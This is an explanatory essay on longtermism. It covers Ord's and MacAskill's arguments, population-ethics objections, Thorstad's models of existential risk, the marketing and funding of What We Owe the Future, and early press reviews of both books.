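Ord's case in *The Precipice* depends less on the number of future people. He argues that people today inherited their languages, crops, sciences and institutions from earlier generations. They can never repay those generations but can pass the inheritance on, and a generation that let it end would fail the dead as well as the unborn. He also thinks a civilisation that gambles with its whole future lacks prudence and patience, much as a reckless person does. He adds that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can understand it or act for moral reasons. If so, their extinction would be a loss on a cosmic scale. Ord has since said that he favours a definition of longtermism broad enough to include reasons about the past.

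These reasons appeal to people who distrust large multiplications, and they don't require anyone to think that more people are always better. But a government can't use them to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion. They also apply mainly to the end of humanity or its projects, so they are less useful for choosing between two futures in which civilisation survives.

### Is it good to create happy people?

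The child on the trail exists whether or not the hiker clears up the glass, but if humanity went extinct, most of the people affected would never exist. Many people have what philosophers call the *intuition of neutrality*, that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse, apart from the effects on others. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not be a further loss.

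MacAskill uses an example about migraines to argue against neutrality, the view that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. A couple can have a child now who will suffer from migraines but otherwise live well, wait and have a different child who will not have migraines, or have no child. If neutrality is right, having either child is exactly as good as having none, so the two births are equally good. But having the healthy child is plainly better, so neutrality must be wrong.

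Setiya replies that neutral need not mean exactly equal. In his example, being a philosopher, whether well paid or badly paid, may be *on a par* with being a poet, neither better nor worse, even though the well-paid philosopher's job is better than the badly paid one's. In the same way, having either child can be on a par with having none, even though having the healthy child is better than having the one with migraines. This is a good answer to MacAskill, whose argument works only if "neither better nor worse" means "equally good".

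Setiya adds that parents should welcome a child's existence once the child is born, but need not have thought beforehand that the birth would improve the world. A reviewer for City Journal asked how adding something good and nothing bad could fail to improve it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell pressed that objection much further in *Puzzles for Everyone*. If creating happy lives has no value, he argued, the prospect of a utopia is no better than that of a barren rock, and a good enough party for people alive today could make up for the end of the human race. Anyone tempted by the party can imagine that Cleopatra had chosen it two thousand years ago. He also pointed out that people aren't neutral about extra time in their own lives, since most would rather have another happy decade than die tonight.

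A commenter replied that the Cleopatra example begs the question, because people who already exist naturally imagine losing their lives, while someone who never exists loses nothing. Neutrality also implies that it is acceptable for humanity to end only if nobody alive minds. Most people do mind, because they want children or because their work would lose its point if no one carried it on.

In a passage quoted by Long Now Boston, Setiya proposes caring about "the continuation of the human story" instead of the number of lives. On this view, humanity has unfinished business, including injustice, ignorance and untapped creativity. This is close to Ord's argument from the past, and it makes extinction a great loss without implying that a future with twice as many people is twice as good.

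### Alexander's refusal

MacAskill comes close to holding the *total view*, on which the value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it. To allow for doubt, he counts a new life as an improvement only if it is at least slightly better than neutral. The total view notoriously implies what Parfit called the *repugnant conclusion*: for any world of very happy people, a world with enough people whose lives are all barely worth living would be better.

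Alexander shows how a reader can reach that conclusion by small steps. On his scale, 100 is the happiest a person can be, and 0 is a life neither worth living nor worth ending.

- World A has 5 billion people at 100.
- World B has the same people, plus 5 billion more at 80 who take nothing from them. B seems better than A.
- World C has 10 billion people, all at 95. The average has risen from 90 to 95 and the inequality has gone, so C seems better than B.

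Repeating the steps gives 20 billion people at 90, then 40 billion at 85, and so on towards a vast population with lives barely worth living. On the total view, just over 50 trillion people at 0.01 would outweigh World A.

MacAskill accepts that the repugnant conclusion is unintuitive but doesn't think it refutes the total view. He was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that a theory should not be rejected solely because it implies the repugnant conclusion. He also notes that a life barely worth living might not be as bad as it sounds.

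Alexander rejects the argument's first step. He would rather say that creating happy people isn't praiseworthy than accept the conclusion. If pressed for a theory, he would call it bad to create people whose lives are not worth living, and neutral or slightly bad to create people who are happy but less so than average. If someone proved that this theory also has absurd results, he would drop it and look for another. If every theory had absurd results when extended to infinity, he would stop extending them. He admits that this is "anti-intellectual".

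The refusal is more defensible than Alexander claims. Philosophers have shown that every theory of population ethics has some result that most people find very hard to accept, so someone who trusts their preference for World A more than any chain of premises isn't obviously irrational. But people still have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction, and they can't work that out by refusing to theorise. Chappell complains that critics of the total view list its problems but overlook those of their own views.

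MacAskill's programme does not depend entirely on rejecting neutrality. As he says in the book, someone who accepts neutrality should worry more about whether the future is good and less about how long it lasts, so preventing a permanent tyranny would remain a priority. Neutrality most weakens arguments like Bostrom's, which count each person who never lives as a loss.

### Plant's other challenges, and a reply

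Besides objecting that the argument is incomplete, Plant challenges the claims that future people count and that we can help them. MacAskill says distance in time is like distance in space. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas most people of the far future are hypothetical, and he asks whether hypothetical people can be harmed any more than a fictional character like James Bond can.

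A deeper problem is that almost any large policy changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Suppose that under one policy Angela will live in 2300, and under another Bob will live instead and be happier than she would have been. Choosing the second policy doesn't make Angela's life better, because she is never born. And if existing is never better for a person than not existing, the second policy doesn't benefit Bob either. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Plant concludes that, taken literally, the premise that we can make future people's lives go better seems false.

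A longtermist replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that this argument has unacceptable implications. In his or her example, a government buries millions of landmines set to explode in 200 years. The policy changes who will be born, so by Plant's reasoning the mines make nobody's life worse than it would otherwise have been, yet almost everyone would condemn the government. The longtermist therefore dropped the claim about making particular people better off and claimed only that we can make the future better. This is a sensible repair, but it replaces a premise that sounds obvious with one that philosophers dispute, and Plant had complained that MacAskill presented disputed premises as uncontroversial.

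Plant also found no convincing case in the book of anyone who changed the very long-term future on purpose. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it would otherwise have ended, which he thinks is generous, 300 years is short compared with a million. He suspects that the idea appeals to people because they would like to think they can change history, and calls it "altruism for megalomaniacs". The forum reply was that the present differs from the past, because people now have the means to destroy themselves and a community is deliberately trying to influence the far future. This reply is persuasive about extinction, since we don't need a historical precedent to know that extinction is permanent. But it doesn't remove Plant's doubt about changing values, because that claim rests on history.

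Finally, Plant argued that longtermism might not change anyone's priorities. People already have good reasons to worry about pandemics, wars and AI, and MacAskill advises doing things that look good on many views of the future. The forum reply largely conceded that the book was vague about how much society should give up for future generations. Plant explained that he had about 1,500 words and had wanted to give the other side of a one-sided book. He agreed that neutrality weakens the case for longtermism but doesn't destroy it.

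### Why high risk can make the future worth less

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that Ord's high estimate of risk weakens the case for longtermism, even though it seems to strengthen it. He accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, so his objection needs no special theory of ethics. He starts from a simple model that Ord had used.

Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, and suppose that neither ever changes. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the expected value of the future is

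*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At Ord's one in six, this comes to 5*v*, or five centuries' worth of human life. At one in 1,000 it would be 999*v*.

Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century goes up by *fr*. Survival brings the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones, which is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

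*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

The level of risk cancels out because, when the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save humanity, but the future it saves has a lower expected value. Removing a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth of a century's value, and removing all of it is worth one century's value, which raises the total from 5*v* to 6*v*.

These assumptions greatly reduce Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety. With 10 billion lives per century and a constant one in six risk, surviving this century is worth 60 billion lives, not 10^24. Spending $100 to lower the risk by one in a trillion is then worth 0.06 lives instead of a trillion. That is still about twice as good as bednets. If the risk from AI is one in ten, as Ord thinks, rather than the one in 1,000 that Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume, spending $1 billion to prevent 1 per cent of it would be worth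 about 6 lives per $100. So when the risk is high, safety work can still be an excellent use of money even without an astronomically large future.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the larger claim. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk this century is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of time, it is worth 4.5 centuries. If value stays constant, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to more realistic patterns of risk and growth, so that readers can see which assumptions matter most.

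*Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a later paper in which Thorstad accuses longtermists of neglecting how risk accumulates. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep its average risk below about two in a million per century, roughly a ninety-thousandth of Ord's estimate for this century.

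### Will the danger pass?

The most promising rescue is the *time of perils* hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the period its name. Thorstad calculated what removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the danger passes:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
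|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The stakes become very large only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

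Ord hopes that within a few centuries humanity will gain the wisdom to handle its power. He compares humanity to a young person whose strength has developed faster than their judgement. As it matures, humanity could acquire civilisational virtues such as patience, prudence and solidarity, and act to lower the risk and keep it low. The danger would also end if humanity destroyed itself, but that would leave no safe future to value.

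Thorstad thinks the appeal to wisdom lacks detail, so he tests two of the virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would weigh the risk to everyone, whereas separate countries each weigh only the risk to themselves. For a country with 5 per cent of the world's people, unity would multiply the reason to act by at most twenty, and for India or China, which each have more than 15 per cent, by less than seven. The risk has to fall by a much larger factor. More patient institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, have helped a little with climate policy, but Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are.

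He takes more seriously an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later helped MacAskill with his book. As people get richer, each extra purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a rational society spends a growing share of its income on safety. Some economists think pollution follows a similar pattern, rising as a country industrialises and falling once it is rich. In Aschenbrenner's model, consumption raises risk and spending on safety lowers it, and under a range of conditions the risk eventually drops towards zero.

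Thorstad objects that the largest risks in Ord's table come from new technology, not from consumption. Safety research can also create dangers. A system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it, which is why Ord is wary of developing such a system. The model also describes a society that spends its money optimally, whereas every country has an incentive to leave the cost of global safety to others. Ord makes the same complaint about how little governments spend now.

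Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, because he thinks the question is too large for one paper. This is a serious omission, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk. Humanity may face the transition to AGI only once, and an AGI that stayed under control might help to prevent pandemics and wars. But the other hazards in Ord's table add up to about 9 per cent, and if that risk recurred every century, the future after AGI would be worth only about ten centuries. The time of perils hypothesis therefore requires AI to reduce those dangers too. A single power strong enough to reduce them could also be the permanent regime that MacAskill fears.

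### Does anyone need longtermism to take the risks seriously?

These disasters threaten many people who are already alive. Alexander made this point in a 2022 post, *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, which he quotes in his review. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If that was right, he wrote, unaligned AI might kill any reader under about 50, along with everyone they knew. He thought it odd to begin instead by asking whether people should care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

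Lifland replied that people can be confident that work on existential risk is more valuable than work on any other cause only if they accept longtermism. Alexander was not convinced, because Lifland's own near-term calculation still ranked AI first, with only animal welfare close behind. Alexander assumed that MacAskill saw important questions on which longtermism and a near-term outlook give different answers, since MacAskill had written a book to promote longtermism, but he could not tell from the book what those questions were.

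Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), goes further and argues that longtermism is the wrong basis for public policy. They object that a common longtermist argument proves too much. If 10^24 people are still to come, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save, in expectation, more than a hundred times as many lives as there are people alive today. A government that acted on this would have to impose extreme burdens on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy could do.

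Shulman and Thornley propose that governments judge efforts to prevent catastrophes by the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to road safety and pollution. American agencies value saving one life at roughly $10 million. At that value, reducing by one in 1,000 the chance that a catastrophe will kill everyone would save an expected 330,000 of America's 330 million people and be worth about $3.3 trillion, without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. They conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention than they do now. They would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations.

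Ord disagreed in part. He thinks many moral views must regard it as especially bad for one generation to end humanity, so a government can give extra weight to preventing this without imposing extreme costs. Another objection was that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants but bores or repels voters. Shulman and Thornley answer that they are proposing a standard for how much to spend, and that campaigners may use longtermist arguments if these help governments reach that level of spending.

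The two outlooks differ most clearly when a risk is small. According to Greaves and MacAskill, the chance that an asteroid wider than 10 kilometres will hit the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million, and finding the asteroids of that size not yet detected would cost up to $1.2 billion. If such an impact killed all 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss would be about 53 lives. At that cost, even a search that was certain to prevent the disaster would require more than $22 million per life, over twice the American standard. A longtermist who expects 10^24 future people would still consider the search very good value for money.

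Cost-benefit analysis for people now alive also differs from longtermism on harms that begin slowly. It gives strong reasons to prevent an AI takeover that would kill those people, but much weaker reasons to stop a comfortable, slightly unjust order from becoming permanent, because most of its victims would live centuries from now. MacAskill's concern about lock-in therefore depends on longtermism much more than Ord's concern about extinction does.

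## How was What We Owe the Future promoted, and what did it cost?

MacAskill wanted the case for future generations to reach people who don't read philosophy journals. In March 2022, five months before *What We Owe the Future* was published, he asked fellow effective altruists to pre-order it immediately, telling them this was probably the most valuable thing they could do to help the launch. Scott Alexander did so but forgot about it, and he recalls in his *Book Review* that he was puzzled when a copy arrived.

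### The appeal for pre-orders

The New York Times counts pre-orders as sales in a book's first week, so months of early orders can put a book on the bestseller list as soon as it comes out. MacAskill wanted to make the list mainly for the attention. He hoped to use the launch "as a springboard for wider promotion of longtermism" and to get journalists and influencers talking about the idea. He also cited a 2004 study which found that making the list raised sales by 57 per cent for first-time authors, but by only 13 or 14 per cent for the average book over its first year. MacAskill had already published *Doing Good Better*, so the lower figure was probably the better guide.

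MacAskill also worried about running out of books. If Amazon and Barnes & Noble saw his as "just another philosophy book", they would stock few copies and make no effort to sell them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had sold out after Elon Musk tweeted about it, and lost momentum while buyers waited for more copies. The publisher of *What We Owe the Future* had planned to print only as many copies as it would of a typical philosophy book, and a reprint can take over a month. His team hoped that early orders would persuade the publisher to print more.

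Abie Rohrig joined the team to run publicity after the book was written. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as abier, Rohrig recommended the hardback over the e-book because the hardcover bestseller list attracts more notice and is easier to get onto than the list that combines both formats. Sales through a range of booksellers also helped, so MacAskill gave out different links in different places. When a reader objected that $30 was a lot to ask, Rohrig replied that the publisher set the price, and later announced a code for 25 per cent off at Barnes & Noble until 22 April. Eight buyers, chosen at random, would get to talk to MacAskill on Zoom.

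For the first few months, the campaign was aimed mostly at people in the movement. MacAskill asked supporters whose followers were largely outsiders to wait until nearer the launch before promoting the book, since people rarely buy a book so far ahead. Rohrig planned to start publicly asking for pre-orders in mid-June. Meanwhile, he asked forum members which influential people should get a copy and which shows and websites were worth advertising on. One idea was to hand out bookmarks at the movement's conferences that had a QR code linking to the order page.

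### Publicists in two countries

Rohrig had studied philosophy and mathematics and worked with groups that campaign on organ donation and clinical trials. Rohrig is now chief of staff in the chief executive's office at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for some of the promotion of both Ord's and MacAskill's books. Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Abie Rohrig* says that Rohrig now also advises other authors on publishing their books.

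In Britain, Oneworld won the book in an auction that The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations* calls hotly contested, and made it a "superlead" title, one of the few that a publisher backs most heavily. Riot Communications, a publicity agency, ran a "major PR campaign" for the British edition, in which several novelists who write about the future were to describe a happy future. MacAskill told the magazine that novels such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had shown how bad things might get, but that fiction rarely showed how good they could be. A QR code in the book took readers to his own attempt to depict a good future.

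The Bookseller also reported that all of MacAskill's proceeds would go to charity. High sales could still greatly benefit the movement he had helped to found. While promoting the book, he told people that one thing they could do was give to the Longtermism Fund, which Giving What We Can had just set up.

### August 2022

Most of the coverage came within a few weeks. MacAskill's *Media* page lists a New Yorker profile from 15 August, the day before American publication, and a Time cover story about effective altruism from 22 August. It also lists August interviews with the journalist Ezra Klein, the economist Tyler Cowen and the podcasters Sam Harris and Tim Ferriss. Alexander's list adds the New York Times, Vox, NPR, the BBC, The Atlantic and Wired. By the day after publication, one admirer had found ten podcast appearances and eleven articles. In September MacAskill appeared on the American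 satirical news programme *The Daily Show*.

The emphasis on podcasts was probably deliberate. Another author in the movement, who was planning a launch in Spain, later wrote that podcasts reach many more people than launch events do, and that Rohrig stresses this too.

MacAskill had told supporters that a place on the bestseller list would lead to more press. But the New Yorker profile came out before the book's first week of sales began, so the listing can't have led to it. More likely, the early coverage helped the book onto the list by increasing sales.

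The best-known endorsement came from Musk, who tweeted that the book was "a close match for my philosophy". The team had been thinking about such a tweet since the spring, because a similar one had made *Superintelligence* sell out in shops. MacAskill had already messaged Musk privately, suggesting that Musk buy Twitter with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then one of effective altruism's largest donors. This doesn't show that anyone asked Musk for the endorsement.

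It is harder to say how much advertising the campaign bought. One forum reader noticed that a "ridiculous number" of the YouTube channels they followed had put out videos connected with the book, but did not say whether anyone had paid for them. The outlets that interviewed or profiled MacAskill had their own reasons to do so, since the movement was rich and growing quickly and he was its best-known founder.

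Alexander joked that people write books to have a public relations campaign, and that by this measure MacAskill was the greatest English writer since Shakespeare. The joke is close to what MacAskill had told his supporters in March. The philosopher Alice Crary, a hostile critic, makes a similar point in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. She calls the publicity a "coming out party" for ideas already influential in Silicon Valley and at elite universities but that few other people had heard of.

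The coverage also tied those ideas to one person, MacAskill. On publication day a forum user asked him whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or an independent scholar. He answered that he represented only himself, but knew that people would treat him as speaking for the movement. He expected the profiles in Time and the New Yorker to make this worse, and asked for advice on handling it.

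### A milder thesis for a wider public

Torres argues that marketing shaped the book's message as well as its launch. In a 2019 forum post, MacAskill discussed whether "longtermism" should mean the strong view or the weaker one. He thought the strong view was probably right but preferred to use the word for the weaker one, which the book defends. His reason was that much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, would find the weaker view attractive. He expected to achieve most of what he wanted if people accepted that the long-run future was one important priority among others.

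Torres is right that MacAskill chose the definition partly for its appeal. But MacAskill explained the choice publicly, and he had openly defended the stronger view the year before the book came out. A modest claim is also easier to support with argument, so choosing one isn't in itself deceptive. Still, it is fair to complain that someone who read only the book might not realise how much further MacAskill was inclined to go.

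Torres has less evidence for a second charge, that MacAskill hid the stranger parts of his outlook. In their 2021 paper, he and Greaves considered a future in which the Milky Way holds some 10^45 digital people, conscious beings who live in computer simulations. The book barely mentions digital minds, except as a possible source of extra researchers. When a Reddit user asked whether the book touched on the subject, MacAskill replied that he had really wanted to discuss it but ran out of space. Torres guesses that MacAskill feared the subject would sound too weird. The guess is reasonable, since MacAskill has said that AI risk did badly in public message testing.

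### Number seven, with a dagger

On the day of publication, *What We Owe the Future* ranked 52nd among Amazon's bestsellers. Supporters on the forum talked of overtaking *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, which ranked 21st. The book then reached number seven on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction list.

The newspaper's one-line summary described What We Owe the Future as a book about what to do now so that civilisation would rebound if it collapsed. Forum readers complained that this covered only a small part of the book and wondered where the summary had come from. A likely source is the book's publicity, which included the words "We must ensure that civilization would rebound if it collapsed".

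The entry also carried a dagger, which the newspaper prints when some shops report bulk orders. Companies and conference organisers often buy a book in bulk for good reasons, but authors also do it to push their book up the list. The dagger doesn't show which kind of order was reported or how many copies were involved.

When forum members asked about it, Rohrig said that the organisers of a couple of events where MacAskill was speaking had bought large numbers of copies for the audience. Several university groups had also placed large orders in early summer for their autumn reading groups, while the team was trying to get the publisher to increase the first printing. Rohrig added that these purchases "constituted a minority of sales".

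That is a believable account of why the groups ordered early. But an order that enlarges the print run can also count towards the first week's sales, so the same purchase may have served both aims. The team knew that the lists treat different kinds of order differently. In the spring, Rohrig had told supporters that "organic" sales mattered most at that stage, meaning orders of 20 copies or fewer from individuals, with no giveaway or reimbursement scheme behind them. Large giveaways, like those already under way for *The Precipice*, could wait until after the launch. But in his appeal, MacAskill had also invited groups that wanted 20 or more copies for the autumn to get in touch about a central order.

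One commenter asked whether a minority of sales meant just under half or something more like 10 per cent or 1 per cent. Another asked whether the movement's central organisations, some of which MacAskill worked for or helped to govern, had repeatedly urged the university groups to buy in bulk. This second commenter also doubted that bulk orders from affiliated groups were the best way to prevent a shortage. Nobody in the discussion answered either question. The listing is good evidence that the public wanted the book if bulk orders were 1 per cent of sales, but much weaker evidence if they were 45 per cent, because the book might have placed far lower without them.

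### Where the $10 million figure came from

The most widely repeated claim about the campaign is that it had a budget of $10 million. The figure comes from Torres, who did not use it at first. The September article on marketing described a "media blitz" without giving a cost, as did *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), which Salon published on 20 November.

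The number appeared two days later in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022) referred to an "enormous promotional budget of roughly $10 million". A reader soon asked in the comments how MacAskill had got $10,000,000 to promote his book, as if he had already received it.

Torres explained the figure in December, in Truthdig's *The Grift Brothers*. An unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the matter" had said that MacAskill hired several public relations firms and paid one of them $12,000 a month. The same person said MacAskill's team had "floated" a $10 million ceiling for the whole promotional budget, thanks partly to support from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy.

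This is a much smaller claim than the one in the Bulletin. A team that discusses a maximum budget may later settle on a lower one, and may not spend all of that either. But the claim grew as people repeated it. By its end, the Truthdig article was claiming that leaders of the movement had been "offered literally millions" to boost book sales. Someone later wrote on the forum that it was weird that "millions were spent". When others asked for a source, the commenter could find only Torres and withdrew the comment until there was a figure to discuss.

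Other forum users doubted the $10 million figure. One calculated that at the $12,000 a month Torres reported, MacAskill would have had to hire nearly 140 firms for six months to spend that much, and suggested that somebody had added a zero or two. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only publicists' fees. A campaign can also spend money on advertising, events and free books, and $10 million would buy about 333,000 copies at $30 each. The calculation therefore shows that the fee Torres reported can't account for the total, but not that nobody ever proposed spending $10 million. Another user said some of the money might have been the publisher's.

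The monthly fee is easier to believe, although it comes from the same anonymous source, and it would still make this an expensive launch. In *Do Authors Really Need to Spend Their Own Money*, Maris Kreizman quotes the Guardian's figures for authors who pay for their own promotion: up to $16,000 for a publicity campaign and $15,000 for a book tour. At $12,000 a month, six months would cost $72,000, four and a half times the top price for a campaign, and Torres's source said there were several firms.

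John Halstead, who had worked on the book's research, answered the Bulletin article for MacAskill's team but did not mention the budget. In *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, Halstead (2022) objected to what he considered the most serious allegation, that MacAskill had thanked five climate experts whom nobody had consulted. He said the team had consulted four of them and had credited the fifth by mistake.

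On publication day, a forum user asked MacAskill how he planned to deal with bad publicity, and warned that many people would see silence as damning. He replied that some criticism was well worth answering, but that it was often best not to engage with critics who clearly misrepresented their opponents. His supporters generally saw Torres as that kind of critic, so the silence about money should not be treated as an admission. But it meant that the only public figure for the budget came from a critic.

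The amount spent matters more here than it would for most books, because effective altruists ask donors to compare what different uses of money achieve. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of $4,000 per life saved by bednets. At that rate, $10 million would save about 2,500 people and $72,000 would save 18. One forum member wondered how anyone could be confident enough in a book's effects to spend heavily on it, especially a book that the member thought was worse than *The Precipice*. Another thought *What We Owe the Future* was not a very good book, but still considered a large marketing budget reasonable for an author who believed the book was important.

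When MacAskill said on *The Daily Show* that he gives away half his income, the audience applauded. Torres also accused him of misleading viewers by not mentioning the money behind his publicity. The promotional budget was not part of MacAskill's income, and he could give away half of what he earned however much other people spent on his book. But the audience might have been interested to know that a billionaire had reportedly helped to pay for the campaign that brought him onto the show.

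### The grants on record

Open Philanthropy's public list of grants includes several that paid for promotion of the two books. The largest, described in Open Philanthropy's *Eon Essay Contest*, funded a competition about *The Precipice*. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna give most of their money, lists a different amount for one of the grants.

| Book | Purpose | Date | Amount | Record |
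|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Promotion by the Centre for Effective Altruism (two grants) | January 2020 | $38,350 | Open Philanthropy |
| *The Precipice* | Copies for a conference at Stanford | – | Up to $24,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| *The Precipice* | The same copies | – | $9,931 | Good Ventures |
| *The Precipice* | Essay contest (two grants) | October 2021 | $240,000 | Open Philanthropy, earlier version |
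| *The Precipice* | The same contest | October 2021 | $195,470 | Open Philanthropy, later version |
| *The Precipice* | Essay contest | January 2023 | $73,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| *The Precipice* | Essay contest | March 2024 | $76,382 | Open Philanthropy |
| *What We Owe the Future* | Essay contest | – | $80,500 | Open Philanthropy |
| *What We Owe the Future* | Student groups' copies, through Effective Ventures Foundation | March 2023 | $37,128 | Open Philanthropy |
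| *What We Owe the Future* | Student groups' copies, through Effective Ventures Foundation USA | March 2023 | $75,617 | Open Philanthropy |

If the lower figure is used wherever there are two, the grants for Ord's book total $393,133, about twice the $193,245 for MacAskill's. The higher figures bring Ord's total to $451,732. Either way, more than 85 per cent of the money for Ord's book went to the essay contests, whose organisers posted free copies to entrants, paid people to read the essays and gave cash prizes. The later contests were open to high school students and other young people. These grants therefore did little to promote *The Precipice* when it came out, just before the pandemic, but Open Philanthropy was still paying to get it to young readers four years later.

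The contest for *What We Owe the Future*, run by Michael West and collaborators, worked in much the same way, and some of the money went to marketing. Open Philanthropy classified these grants as "growing" the community of people who work on catastrophic risks.

The two grants for student groups are relevant to the dagger. They repaid organisers who had bought copies for reading groups and club events. Together they came to $112,745, which would cover about 3,800 copies at $30 each, or 5,000 with a 25 per cent discount. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA*, an entry in a database of grants, dates the American grant to March 2023, and Open Philanthropy made the British one at the same time. Some of the money may have paid for orders that university groups placed before publication, but it may equally have paid for copies they bought months later. If it did cover the early orders,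 the first week's total included the kind of sale that Rohrig had contrasted with organic ones.

The grants for MacAskill's book add up to less than 2 per cent of $10 million. This doesn't refute Torres's source, because none of the grants was for the launch itself or covered the publicists, Rohrig's work, the events or any advertising. Neither Open Philanthropy's list nor Halstead's letter gives a budget for those. The publicists' invoices or the team's accounts would settle the question.

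Under the Stanford grant, Open Philanthropy agreed to pay up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice*, but Good Ventures recorded a final cost of $9,931, about two fifths of the limit.

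## What did newspapers, magazines and political critics make of the books?

The publicity campaign brought *What We Owe the Future* reviews from across the political spectrum, and the reviewers disagreed sharply. *The Precipice* had won mostly praise two years earlier, though some reviewers raised objections to Ord's book that MacAskill later faced too.

### *The Precipice* at the start of the pandemic

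In a Spectator review titled *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, Chivers (2020) called *The Precipice* "splendid". Chivers had written a book on a similar subject, but he still found stories in Ord's that he didn't know. In one, an American air force captain on Okinawa received an order to launch nuclear missiles during the Cuban Missile Crisis. He refused, reasoning that the alert level should have risen to a state of war first. He also sent two men to the next control centre with orders to shoot the lieutenant there if he tried to launch without confirmation. Chivers admired Ord's habit of answering counterarguments in advance and his affection for humanity. Chivers's one complaint was that the remedies were at times "woolly". Ord often recommends prudence, but Chivers couldn't tell what that would mean for hundreds of governments.

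Other newspapers also praised the research. The Evening Standard's David Sexton called the book "startling and rigorous". In the Sunday Times, Bryan Appleyard thought Ord's treatment of the science "exemplary", but he was sceptical about some of the moral philosophy and doubted that the book could turn humanity away from self-destruction. The Irish Times found Ord "relentlessly upbeat" and was not entirely convinced that AI and new pandemics might be more dangerous than climate change or nuclear war.

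By April 2020 much of the world was in lockdown, and a short notice in the New Yorker said *The Precipice* seemed "made for the present moment". *Defending the far future*, Sparrow's review in the Australian Book Review, called it a strange time to be reading about risk, since people had been trying to manage risks every time they left the house and had learned how bad they were at it.

Jim Holt wrote the most searching review, for The New York Review of Books in February 2021. He admired Ord and *The Precipice*, and thought its policy proposals reasonable and cheap, but complained that Ord never says how much people should sacrifice for the future. If each century of civilisation is worth *V* and existential risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect about six centuries, worth 6*V*. Permanently halving the risk would double that to 12*V*, and permanently removing all human-caused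 risk would raise it to 10,000*V*. Each reduction makes the next one more valuable, so Holt feared people would become "moral slaves" to the future and neglect poverty and climate change.

Holt's calculations hold only if reductions in risk are permanent. In Thorstad's model, removing the risk for one century adds only one century's worth of value. Ord's request was also modest. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on protecting its future as on ice cream. Holt estimated that this was more than a hundred times what the world spent on protecting its future at the time. But Holt was right that Ord gives no rule for when to stop.

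Holt preferred a selfish reason for wanting humanity to continue, which he took from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. If people knew that humanity would end soon after their own deaths, much of what they do, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would lose its point. This gives them a reason to want humanity to last only long enough to give their projects meaning, and Holt thought later generations could look after the future beyond that.

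### Reviews of *What We Owe the Future*

Oliver Burkeman reviewed MacAskill's book enthusiastically in the Guardian. According to City Journal, the newspaper called the book "a thrilling perspective for humanity". In the Financial Times, Harford (2022) presented future people as an unseen group whose interests everyone else had neglected.

In his Literary Review piece, *Save the Children's Children*, Baggini welcomed a counterweight to short-term thinking but found MacAskill's approach "disconcertingly Olympian". He wrote that every child has an equal right to love and care, but that a parent who gave their own child no more than any other would be a monster. He complained that MacAskill deals with such special relationships in a single page and says they do not change his conclusion.

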